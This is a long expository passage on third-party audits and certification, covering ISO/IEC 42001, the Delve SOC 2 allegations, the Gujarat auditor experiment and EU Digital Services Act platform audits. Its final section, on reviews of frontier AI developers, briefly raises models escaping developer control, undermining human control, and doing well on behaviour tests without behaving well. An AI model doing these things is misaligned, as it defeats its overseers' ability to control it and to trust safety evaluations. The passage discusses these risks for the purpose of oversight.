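Two requirements fit Power's argument less well. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the firm has achieved its AI objectives, so a firm that promised a 4% limit and measured 12% should not pass just because its paperwork is in order. Audit teams must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Auditors therefore do consider results, but they judge them mainly against targets that the firm chose.

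An audit of procedures can also improve the product indirectly. Firm A might never have counted its older customers separately without having to write an impact assessment, and the 12% would be harder to ignore once someone had seen it. Power later accepted, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may enhance them.

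### Evidence about next month's version

Critics complain that management certification ignores the product, and defenders reasonably reply that the product keeps changing. A firm that releases a new version every week will release about 50 between annual tests. Performance can also change when the software does not, for example because customers buy phones with different cameras. The standard's guidance recommends that firms monitor both kinds of change.

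Suppose each weekly version has a 4% chance of introducing a serious fault. Even if an outside laboratory finds today's version faultless, the chance that none of the next 52 versions introduces one is only 12% (0.96^52). If the firm tests every version before release and stops nine out of ten faulty ones, the chance of a serious fault reaching customers falls to 0.4% a week, and the chance of a year without one rises to 81%. A buyer who can have only one should therefore prefer good evidence of that release process to a clean test of today's version.

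The certificate is evidence that the firm has a release test, but not that the test catches nine faults in ten. If the test caught only one in ten, the chance of a faultless year would be about 15%, hardly better than with no test. Firm A's release test would also let the 12% through every week, because the firm doesn't count it as a fault. An auditor could provide some of the missing evidence by slipping deliberately faulty versions into the release process and publishing how many the firm caught, but the certification rules do not require this.

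### Whether certification changes outcomes

Researchers have had longer to study ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and ISO 14001, its environmental counterpart. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel matched employers that had adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that had not. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and sales, jobs and pay grew faster at those that survived. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

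This is good evidence that adopters did better as businesses but weaker evidence that the standard was the reason. A company with ambitious managers may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to grow, and matching companies on past records can't fully rule that out. Some large customers also buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate can raise sales without improving the product.

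A study of ISO 14001 is more relevant to AI, because that standard also leaves performance levels to the organisation. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined about 3,700 American industrial facilities in 2005, using a statistical model to account for facilities choosing whether to join. They found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with clean air rules. Better management can therefore bring better results even when the standard doesn't specify them. But these facilities also faced legal limits on pollution and government inspectors who could penalise them. Firm A has no comparable limit on how many older customers it can wrongly reject, so the result may not carry over.

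No published study appears to have tested whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces errors or harm. There has been little to study so far, since Automation Anywhere claimed to be among the first 100 certified companies when it announced its October 2025 certificate. Researchers could start with products that anyone can buy, such as speech-to-text services, and compare how error rates for different groups change at certified companies and at similar uncertified ones. They would need to start measuring before certification.

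### Certifying the product instead

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, runs CertifAIEd, a scheme that can certify a particular AI system. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A CertifAIEd assessor would examine the passport software itself, including how the firm had dealt with bias, so the result would be closer to what the bank wants to know.

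It would also go out of date sooner than a certificate for the firm's management, and it would not settle which error rate is acceptable for older customers. If the firm received a mark but did not publish its figures, the bank still could not compare the firm with a rival that had the same mark.

A buyer might reasonably want both kinds of certificate. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 allows a product certifier to take an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate into account instead of repeating the same checks. The certifier could then use the time saved to test the software on people over 70.

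## Auditors paid by those they audit: the Delve allegations and a field experiment

The two passport-software firms in the last example had honest, careful certifiers, although each firm had chosen and paid its own. Most of the audits and certificates described so far depend on the same arrangement, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client to a competitor. If the auditor overlooks the fault instead, readers of the report can't repeat the work to discover it.

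Reputation should limit this, but only if readers learn about an auditor's mistakes and care about them. Nobody would then want a clean report from a firm whose clean reports keep proving wrong. A buyer who files a supplier's certificate without reading it gives the auditor no reason to be thorough.

### What Delve sold

In 2023 two students left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build Delve, an American company whose software prepares other companies for security and privacy audits. Delve promised that AI agents would collect the evidence in place of staff. It reportedly served more than 1,000 companies in 50 countries, including the AI start-ups Lovable, Bland and Wispr Flow (Curry, 2026, *Delve Compliance Scandal Exposes AI Vendor Risk Gaps*). Investors valued Delve at $300 million in July 2025.

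Delve's main business was SOC 2 reports, which describe how a company protects its customers' data. Large buyers often demand them from software suppliers. A SOC 2 report is a licensed accountant's opinion, though people speak of "SOC 2 certification". In the Journal of Accountancy article *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) says the report gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit. Delve also prepared clients for certificates under ISO 27001, a management system standard for information security.

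### What the leaked drafts contain

On 18 March 2026 an anonymous author, who claimed to work for a former client of Delve, accused the company of faking compliance (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). The author worked with people at other clients and used a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports. They compared the text of 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same stock sentences in 493 of them, including a sentence that makes little sense.

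Of these, 259 were Type II reports, in which an auditor must test whether each security measure worked over a period of time. According to DeepDelver, all 259 contained the same test procedures and conclusions, with the same word missing. Some drafts included the auditor's final opinion before the client had supplied a description of itself, a network diagram or a signature.

All 259 reports stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left during the period. This is especially hard to explain as coincidence. Even if each company had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in those months, the chance that none of the 259 did would be about two in a million (0.95^259). Every report also stated that the company had made no significant change to its key staff. If the files are authentic, the conclusions in the drafts almost certainly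 came from a template and not from tests.

DeepDelver goes further and alleges that audit firms signed the template without checking anything, that Delve supplied invented evidence such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that its leaders knew. The drafts alone can't prove these claims. The author admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a customer false answers based on them. Someone in that position knows the product well but has a motive to blame the supplier. The accountant and commentator Blake Oliver, who had not verified the allegations, considered them specific enough to take seriously (Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*).

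### Delve's answers

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports. Delve says its platform gives auditors access to the evidence and gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed, independent auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also says that customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from its network, that similar wording is normal because many clients adopt the same controls, and that the board minutes were templates for customers to correct.

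This reasonably explains why descriptions of security measures would be similar, but not why a draft would contain test results, since by Delve's own account the draft comes before the testing. The final reports could still be sound if the auditors later replaced the stock conclusions with their own, but if they signed the drafts unchanged, their opinions were worthless. An investigator with the final reports and the auditors' working papers could find out which happened.

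Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more apologetic in a second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and conceded that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, offering all active customers a free new audit and halting any automation that interacted with auditors' work. These are substantial changes for a company that had described its auditors as established and independent, but they are not an admission of fraud.

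Kaushik also said that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen the spreadsheet to run a smear campaign. In an earlier email, which DeepDelver reproduces, he had said that human error made a document public. Both accounts could be true, but they have no bearing on who wrote the auditors' conclusions.

### Since the allegations

The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of Delve's founders called this "parting ways". Delve stopped giving product demonstrations, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that three clients, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. Clients and investors had good reasons to distance themselves whether or not the allegations were true, so their reactions are poor evidence of what Delve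 did.

ComplianceHub.Wiki lists Delve as a defendant in one of several lawsuits over a data breach at the AI company Mercor. Being sued proves nothing about the reports, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations.

The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes instructions issued in May 2026 to the accountants who inspect one another's firms. A firm's work does not meet professional standards if its reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients because it has not tailored them to each client's risks. Auditors who signed the leaked template unchanged would therefore have broken their profession's rules, even if every client's security was good.

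### The same chain for AI certificates

Nearly all of the leaked documents concerned data security, not whether an AI model was accurate, fair or safe, so the affair is not direct evidence about AI audits.

But a buyer who relies on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate depends on a similar arrangement. The supplier chooses and pays the certifier and assembles the evidence, perhaps with software like Delve's. The buyer normally sees only the certificate. The same general rules for certifiers apply to ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Additional accreditation rules forbid AI certifiers to advise their clients, which reduces one conflict of interest, but the client still pays. A client could also deceive an honest certifier by submitting minutes of a meeting that never happened.

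Mistakes in AI certificates may also take longer to discover than mistakes in security reports. A data breach gives a company's customers reason to ask whether its security report was accurate, but when hiring software turns away too many women, each applicant sees only her own rejection and may not suspect a pattern.

### The experiment in Gujarat

A scandal can't show how often auditors mislead readers when nobody leaks their files. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that measured this at 473 plants in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many polluting plants to have environmental audits. The paper calls the auditors "third-party" in the certifiers' sense, since the plants paid them.

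Under the usual arrangement, a plant hired an auditor, agreed a fee and paid it. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The researchers left 240 plants under this arrangement and randomly chose 233 for a reformed one, which worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant.
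- Independent engineers visited a random sample of plants soon after the auditor and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the usual arrangement. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but according to the engineers, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

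On those figures, 93 of every 100 plants received a clean report, and at least 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A regulator who knew nothing about a plant would have put the chance of a violation at 59%. After reading a clean report, the regulator should still have put it at 56% or more, so the audits provided almost no information.

Auditors under the reform were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so incompetence is unlikely to explain the earlier figures.

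The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, and most of it came from the heaviest polluters. They also had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

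The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence about auditors' incentives than the Delve documents, because plants were randomly assigned to the reform, but it applies less directly to AI. Gujarat had a numerical limit and a regulator with power to punish plants that broke it. New York's hiring law has no pass mark and little enforcement, so employers might not change anything even if auditors reported impact ratios more honestly. Pollution readings are also easier to check, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again, while two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company has properly considered the risks of its software.

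### Why the experiment can't single out one element

Every plant in the reform group received all the reforms at once, except the accuracy bonus, which began in the second year. Duflo and colleagues can therefore show that the package worked but not how much each element contributed. Comparing the two years doesn't isolate the bonus's effect either, because auditors and plants also had time to learn how the new system worked.

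Separating the effects of four elements would have required 16 groups, one for each combination, with only about 30 plants in each. Differences between groups that small would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

The elements of the reform may also have depended on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still save a trip by inventing a plausible number if nobody was going to repeat the measurement. If auditors faced checks but still needed the plant's business, they would have to weigh the risk of being caught against that of losing the client. Governments that copy only the cheapest part of the reform should therefore not expect the same 80% effect.

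### The market for AI audits

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) is an early survey of people who audit algorithms. Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, two of whom had repeated the Gender Shades test, identified 438 individuals and 189 organisations that did such audits or closely related work. They surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten. They recommended compulsory independent audits against defined standards, publication of the main findings, and formal evaluation and perhaps accreditation of auditors.

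The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates ISO/IEC 42001 and the enforcement of New York's hiring law. Both have since given companies a reason to buy an audit even if they don't want to learn anything from it.

Such buyers tend to choose on price and speed. DeepDelver says Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 when the client mentioned a competitor. DeepDelver also says some large customers never opened the finished report. Pawlicki, who does not accuse Delve by name, warns of vendors that promise quick SOC reports at very low flat prices, as if every client were the same. A careful auditor will struggle to charge for a thorough audit if neither the supplier nor its customers want one.

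New York's published bias audits don't show whether AI auditors are lenient. Only one auditor awarded passes, and Gerchick and colleagues found no record of it failing a client. It may have passed everyone, or clients who failed may have kept their reports private.

### Licensing auditors

Many people propose licensing AI auditors. The market in the Delve allegations already had this safeguard, because accountants need a licence to sign SOC 2 reports. According to the AICPA, firms in the profession's peer review programme must also be reviewed every three years. In *Our response to the Delve compliance report*, Scape tells its customers that its audit firm, Accorp, had been peer-reviewed. DeepDelver accuses Accorp, among other firms, of approving reports without proper checks. If the accusation is true, neither licensing nor peer review prevented Accorp from doing so.

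A licence is still useful because a regulator can revoke it. Pawlicki says that anyone who signs a fraudulent report while falsely claiming to be a licensed accountant breaks state law. In most places, AI auditors have no comparable licence.

The main objection to licensing auditors is that it keeps people out. Buolamwini and Gebru needed no one's permission to test face software, and ProPublica's journalists would probably not have qualified for an auditor's licence. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring a licence only for audits that satisfy a legal duty and leaving everyone free to publish other tests.

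### Letting a regulator assign the auditor

Assigning auditors to companies addresses the conflict of interest more directly, because auditors can't win more clients by being lenient. The Gujarat experiment supports assignment, at least in combination with central payment and repeat checks.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI. Any qualified engineer can measure particulates, but an auditor who understands hiring software may know little about medical imaging. A regulator would have to draw from a short list of specialists, some of whom might have worked for the company or its rivals. It would also have to set a fee high enough that auditors did not skimp on the work, though companies would complain about paying a generous fee to an auditor they had not chosen.

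Assigning auditors also gives the regulator more power, which a corrupt or politically controlled agency could abuse. Random selection limits favouritism, but only if outsiders can check that the draw was random.

### Checking the work again

A client can still choose its own auditor if a second auditor repeats the checks. Repeat checks work best where the audit produced a number. For example, a second auditor given New York hiring data could recalculate the impact ratios in a day or so, and would quickly notice if the first auditor had used random scores.

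Anyone checking an auditor's work needs to compare several audits, because a boilerplate report can look good on its own and the copying becomes obvious only beside another client's report. According to the new guidance for peer reviewers, one SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk seems high, the guidance suggests comparing several, often about five, from different partners in the firm (Journal of Accountancy). It also has reviewers consider whether the firm finished its work implausibly fast.

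Someone has to pay for this second round and protect the confidential data it uses. Checkers can be lenient too, especially when they belong to the same profession as the auditors. The AICPA has experts re-examine some peer reviews for this reason. Repeat checks also do little to correct an audit that measured the wrong thing, since a second auditor who follows the same criterion will confirm the result.

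### Making auditors liable

An auditor that can be held liable for a poor audit risks more than losing the client. In August 2026 a federal court in New York let investors in the insurer AmTrust sue the accounting firm BDO as a group, according to *BDO Faces AmTrust Investor Class in Suit Claiming Shoddy Audit* (2026). The investors allege that BDO misrepresented how well it had followed auditing standards. AmTrust has acknowledged overstating its income, and the company and its underwriters are settling the claims against them for $19 million. The ruling did not decide whether BDO had done anything wrong.

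Liability and repeat checks work better together than either does alone, because a penalty deters more when the auditor is more likely to be caught. Suppose an AI auditor earns $10,000 a year from a client, expects to keep it for five years, and would certainly lose it by reporting a fault. A false report then protects $50,000 of income. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make honesty more profitable, and a small audit firm would go bankrupt before paying that much. If repeat checks raise the chance to 20%, a penalty of just over $250,000 is enough.

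Companies that relied on a bad report may currently bear much of the risk. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns Delve's clients that they may face the legal exposure if their certifications are flawed. That gives companies a reason to choose auditors more carefully, but a small company can't easily tell a careful auditor from a careless one.

AmTrust's investors can point to money they lost. An applicant rejected by badly audited hiring software has probably never heard of the auditor, did not rely on its report, and would struggle to prove that a better audit would have led to an interview. A legislature could let a public agency sue the auditor on behalf of everyone affected. Auditors would probably respond by raising their fees and narrowing the scope of their audits, and some would stop auditing the riskiest systems.

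## Yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

In 2022 the EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and users' complaints. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, TikTok and Wikipedia, have extra duties. Each must hire an outside auditor at least once a year, at its own expense, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital Services Act*. The platform also chooses the auditor, who therefore has the same reason to be lenient as the certifiers and accountants in the last section.

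Some of the duties that auditors check are simple, such as publishing contact details. Others are very broad. For example, the auditor must decide whether the platform has properly assessed and reduced the risks its service creates for elections, public health and fundamental rights.

### What auditors and platforms must do

Article 37 of the Act requires the audits, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), adopted in October 2023, contains the detailed rules. Auditors need expertise in risk management and algorithms. They must not have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and their fee must not depend on the result. A firm that already audits the platform's accounts may also carry out this audit. The platform must give the auditor access to data, staff and test environments.

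For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks.
- Negative: the platform did not comply.

Each conclusion requires reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why.

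A platform whose audit report is less than fully positive has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" setting out the measures it will take. It may reject a recommendation, but it must give reasons and describe any alternative measures, according to the text of Article 37 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

The platform also helps set the audit criteria. Before the audit, it tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and the auditor bases the criteria on them. The European Commission says the conclusion should be "positive with comments" if the platform meets its benchmarks but the auditor objects to them. Suppose a video platform's benchmark for protecting teenagers is that managers review its policy twice a year. An auditor who found records of two reviews could recommend a better benchmark, but would struggle to fail the platform.

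The same regulation, however, requires more of auditors on risk. They must analyse whether the platform's risk assessment was "appropriate", not just whether it exists, and whether the platform's countermeasures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". To judge the countermeasures, they must, among other things, compare how the platform dealt with each risk before and after introducing them.

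### X's risk assessment and its first auditor

Article 34 of the DSA (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) requires large platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks, including those from their algorithms. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Platforms must consider, among other features, their recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos each user sees.

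The social network X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit, which covered the year to August 2024. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audit reports from the first round and found that only FTI had reached negative conclusions on these two articles. FTI found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data influenced systemic risks. X said it had assessed data-related risks separately, but did not produce the document.

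FTI also criticised how X treated its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", under which X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI expected X to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk.

FTI therefore judged whether X's assessment was complete and, on this policy, whether its reasoning was sound. Most other auditors in the first round mainly checked that a process existed, that the platform had linked each risk to a countermeasure, and that its paperwork matched the law. But FTI's findings are still about X's analysis, so they show that X had not studied its recommender system properly, not how the system affects public debate.

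X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles. It argued that the Commission was already investigating it, that the scope of the duties was uncertain, and that FTI's findings might conflict with the Commission's eventual decision. Albert calls this a weak excuse. Uncertainty about the law is a fair reason to wait on some points, but it doesn't explain why X could not produce a document it said it had.

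X was more cooperative on simpler matters. X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) states that the company fixed a "Contact us" page that had not led users to the right forms. X also agreed to add the grounds for users' complaints to its next transparency report after FTI gave it a negative conclusion for leaving them out.

FTI's three labels were a poor guide to how serious a problem was. FTI saw "insufficient evidence of objectivity" in how X enforced its rules, and thought that X treated accounts with many followers or a checkmark differently. It still rated X "positive with comments" on that duty. X rejected FTI's recommendation, replying that posts from large accounts can spread further and so need priority in moderation. Missing figures are much easier to prove than unequal enforcement, which may be why X failed over missing figures but passed on this duty.

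### The second auditor

X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors in the second round. The law does not forbid this, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically to protect independence.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 75 duties, in three groups:

| Duties | What BDO did |
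| --- | --- |
| 51 | Concluded "positive" or "positive with comments" |
| 14 that nothing had triggered during the period | Checked the design of X's processes, but did not test them in operation |
| 10 under investigation by the Commission | Reached no conclusion |

The last group included assessing and reducing systemic risks. BDO said that the investigation suggested X might not be complying, and that it had not received enough documents explaining the Commission's reasons or criteria to identify all the risks or design adequate tests.

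BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that auditors have not seen. According to Albert, auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, this approach left AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok without conclusions on systemic risk. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the DSA permits the approach, and by December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

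The Commission's own rules seem to require auditors to run tests even during a formal investigation. Auditors must test when they have reasonable doubts about a duty, and those doubts can come from "external indications pointing to audit risks", which a formal investigation appears to be. BDO could have tested X's recommender system and stated which evidence it lacked. FTI had already shown that an auditor could reach conclusions during an investigation.

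X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) contains no new measures, because BDO recommended none. X added that it had "controls and processes in place" for each duty under investigation. After two audits, X had rejected the only recommendations it had received on how it assessed the risks of its recommender system.

### Counting the opinions

In the first round, every service except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second, 19 services received a negative overall opinion, Snapchat received "positive with comments", and only the pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion. These add up to 21 services, but Compact counts 23 in that round. KPMG's *2024 Digital Services Act (DSA) Audit Reports Benchmark* lists Facebook and Instagram separately, which probably explains the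 difference. Temu and XNXX had published no report by December 2025.

These results look harsh largely because a single failure makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with an independent 99% chance of passing each of 75 duties would still have a 53% chance of failing at least one.

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion for another reason. It did not know whether X had complied with the ten duties under investigation. BDO wrote that without those duties the opinion would have been "positive with comments", so it had found no breach. Under the Commission's rules, however, an overall opinion is negative only if the auditor has reached a negative conclusion on at least one duty.

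The conclusions on individual duties tell readers more. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026) gives these shares:

| | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Platforms may have fixed faults that the first audits found, as X did with its contact page. But KPMG audits several of these platforms, so its count includes some of its own audits, and the second round included new services. The shares also add up to 100% in both years, so they apparently leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, X's negative conclusions on systemic risk would have dropped out of the count when it moved from FTI to BDO, although nobody had found any improvement. X alone probably accounts for only a small part of the fall.

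### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules. X's blue checkmark could mislead users about who had been verified, and X also broke the rules on its public archive of advertisements and on researchers' access to public data. BDO's report three months earlier had reached no conclusion on the articles that cover these subjects, so it neither supported nor contradicted the Commission.

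The Commission suspected X of violating its systemic risk duties when it opened its investigation in December 2023, and FTI reported failings in the same area in August 2024. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if FTI had not known what the Commission suspected. By December 2025, the Commission had still not decided whether X had broken these duties, so there was no finding to compare with FTI's.

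Comparisons like these can't show how often auditors are wrong. In most cases where the Commission suspected a breach of the risk duties, the auditor gave no opinion. Most of the favourable opinions were about platforms that the Commission was not investigating on those duties, and the lack of an investigation does not show that a platform complied.

Even a direct contradiction by the Commission would not prove an audit wrong. If an auditor approves a platform's advertising archive and the Commission later finds it inadequate, the two may have looked at different months or interpreted the duty differently, or the Commission may have obtained internal emails that the auditor never saw. A court could also still side with the platform. The case against the auditor would be much stronger if the audit report stated that users could search the archive by advertiser and the Commission showed that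 this search had never worked during the audited year.

### What auditors tested

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, argue that the auditors' methods can't show how a recommender system behaves. They compared four first-round reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three and KPMG the fourth. The auditors had checked the same duties in different ways:

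| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let users change how the recommender system works | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the system over the whole period |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported checking how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, which the Commission was investigating |
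| Do not target advertising using sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Found that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that the advertiser was contractually responsible for its data | Tested whether the system blocked forbidden keywords |

These checks could miss real breaches. A 14-year-old who claims to be 20 passes a check based on stated age, and an advertiser can reach people with a particular illness through their other interests without using a forbidden keyword. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* describes a similar pattern in audits of the rules on influencers' advertising. Auditors judged all eight platforms compliant, though they seemed to interpret the duty differently and some were less rigorous than others.

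Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to financial auditing. If an approval procedure for payments works today, it will probably work next month unless someone changes it. But a recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a check on one day reveals little about the rest of the year. They also observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones based on claims without figures. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern, but if admitting weak evidence made clients look worse, auditors would have an incentive not to admit it.

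The study is limited because the researchers read only the public versions of the audit reports, and confidential annexes may describe more testing. EY's comparison of YouTube's recommendations did test behaviour, though briefly. The law already allows better methods, since the European Commission mentions simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing, in which the auditor deliberately tries to make a system fail.

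### Tests with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose using automated accounts that imitate people. The auditor gives each account an age, a location and interests, lets it watch videos, and records what the platform shows it. An earlier study that used such accounts found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who relied on the platform's explanations would have no reason to doubt them.

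To test whether a platform profiles minors for advertising, the researchers would create two groups of accounts, aged 14 to 17 and 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests. They would build each account's history by searching for and watching videos on topics such as gaming or beauty. They would then run the accounts for up to an hour a day for 20 days, while software counted the advertisements that matched each account's interests. The auditor would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors' accounts received significantly fewer of these advertisements than the adults' accounts.

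That rule needs changing, because the result depends on the size of the test. In this invented example, the platform behaves identically in both tests:

| | Small test | Large test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minors: advertisements matching their interests | 30 of 300 (10%) | 300 of 3,000 (10%) |
| Adults: advertisements matching their interests | 39 of 300 (13%) | 390 of 3,000 (13%) |
| Statistically significant difference | No | Yes |
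| Result under the proposed rule | Platform profiles minors | No finding of profiling |

The auditor could instead compare minors' accounts with one another. Half would build up an interest in gaming and half in beauty, and then all would watch the same videos. If the gaming accounts received clearly more gaming advertisements, the platform would be using their history, since matching advertisements to the current video would affect both groups equally.

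The accounts would be unrealistic even with better statistics. Researchers mostly script the behaviour by intuition, so the accounts cover a small part of what people do and act more rigidly than real teenagers. Each platform needs its own software, which may break when the platform changes its interface. Other researchers have often had trouble replicating such audits. A platform might also detect that the accounts are automated and treat them differently. It could supply official test accounts to avoid this, but it would then know which accounts the auditor was using.

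Simulated users also cannot show whether a company has competent compliance staff or keeps its records, so Solarova and colleagues would use them alongside existing audits. Simulated users are most useful for checking compliance with a ban, such as the one on profiling minors for advertising. For systemic risks, a test might find that new accounts see hateful posts within an hour, but someone would still have to decide how many such posts are too many and whether the platform has done enough.

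### Accounting firms and the meaning of the duties

In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn that large accounting firms and their clients will decide what counts as an "appropriate" risk assessment. Platforms propose benchmarks, auditors comment on them, and platforms take the comments into account in the next year's benchmarks. Over several years, these exchanges could settle the standard with little influence from researchers, civil society or the public. Platforms could also choose auditors with easy benchmarks. Edelman described something similar in American workplaces, where employers' own procedures came to define what the law required.

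Terzis and colleagues offer some evidence that the large firms were likely to dominate. The Commission's first draft did not include the sentence that lets a platform's financial auditor take on its DSA audit. Terzis and colleagues also write that the accountants William Welch Deloitte and Edwin Waterhouse co-wrote an 1868 British railway law that required a form of accounting in which their firms specialised, and that the firms became major railway auditors.

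Terzis and colleagues published their paper before the first audit reports, and two of their expectations proved largely right. They expected large firms to do most of the audits, and EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19. They also expected auditors to use a clause of Article 37 that lets them leave a matter unaudited if they explain why, and many auditors declined to give opinions on systemic risk. The reports provide less support for the fear that these firms would simply approve their clients, since almost every service failed on something. It is harder to tell whether the firms were lenient on the broadest duties, because nobody has repeated their audits.

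Auditors complain that the law gives them too little to measure against. BDO said it lacked the Commission's criteria and warned that different but acceptable benchmarks could produce materially different results. Some platforms agree. During the consultation on the audit rules, Google predicted that auditors would apply reasonable assurance inconsistently, and Booking.com argued that other industries generally reserve it for highly quantitative subjects.

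A lack of guidance alone can't explain why auditors could not judge X or TikTok, because auditors approved other platforms' risk assessments under the same vague articles. The complaint about guidance is still partly fair, since no agreed figure separates an acceptable risk to an election from an unacceptable one.

The Commission could publish more benchmarks, as it did in 2025 with guidelines on protecting minors. Precise benchmarks would make audits easier to compare, but Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards may not suit every platform or keep up with changing technology. Terzis and colleagues suggest an easier step: requiring auditors to list every document they asked for and did not get. Readers of FTI's report would not know that X failed to produce its assessment of data risks if FTI had not chosen to report it.

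## Outside reviews of frontier AI developers

The auditors of social networks struggled to judge a platform's risk to elections, but they could study past elections. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, are also expected to prevent harms that are very rare or have never happened. For example, a model might help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Developers are expected to keep the risk of catastrophe low, but nobody has agreed on a criterion for judging whether they have. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about a model that is more capable than any before it.

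Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

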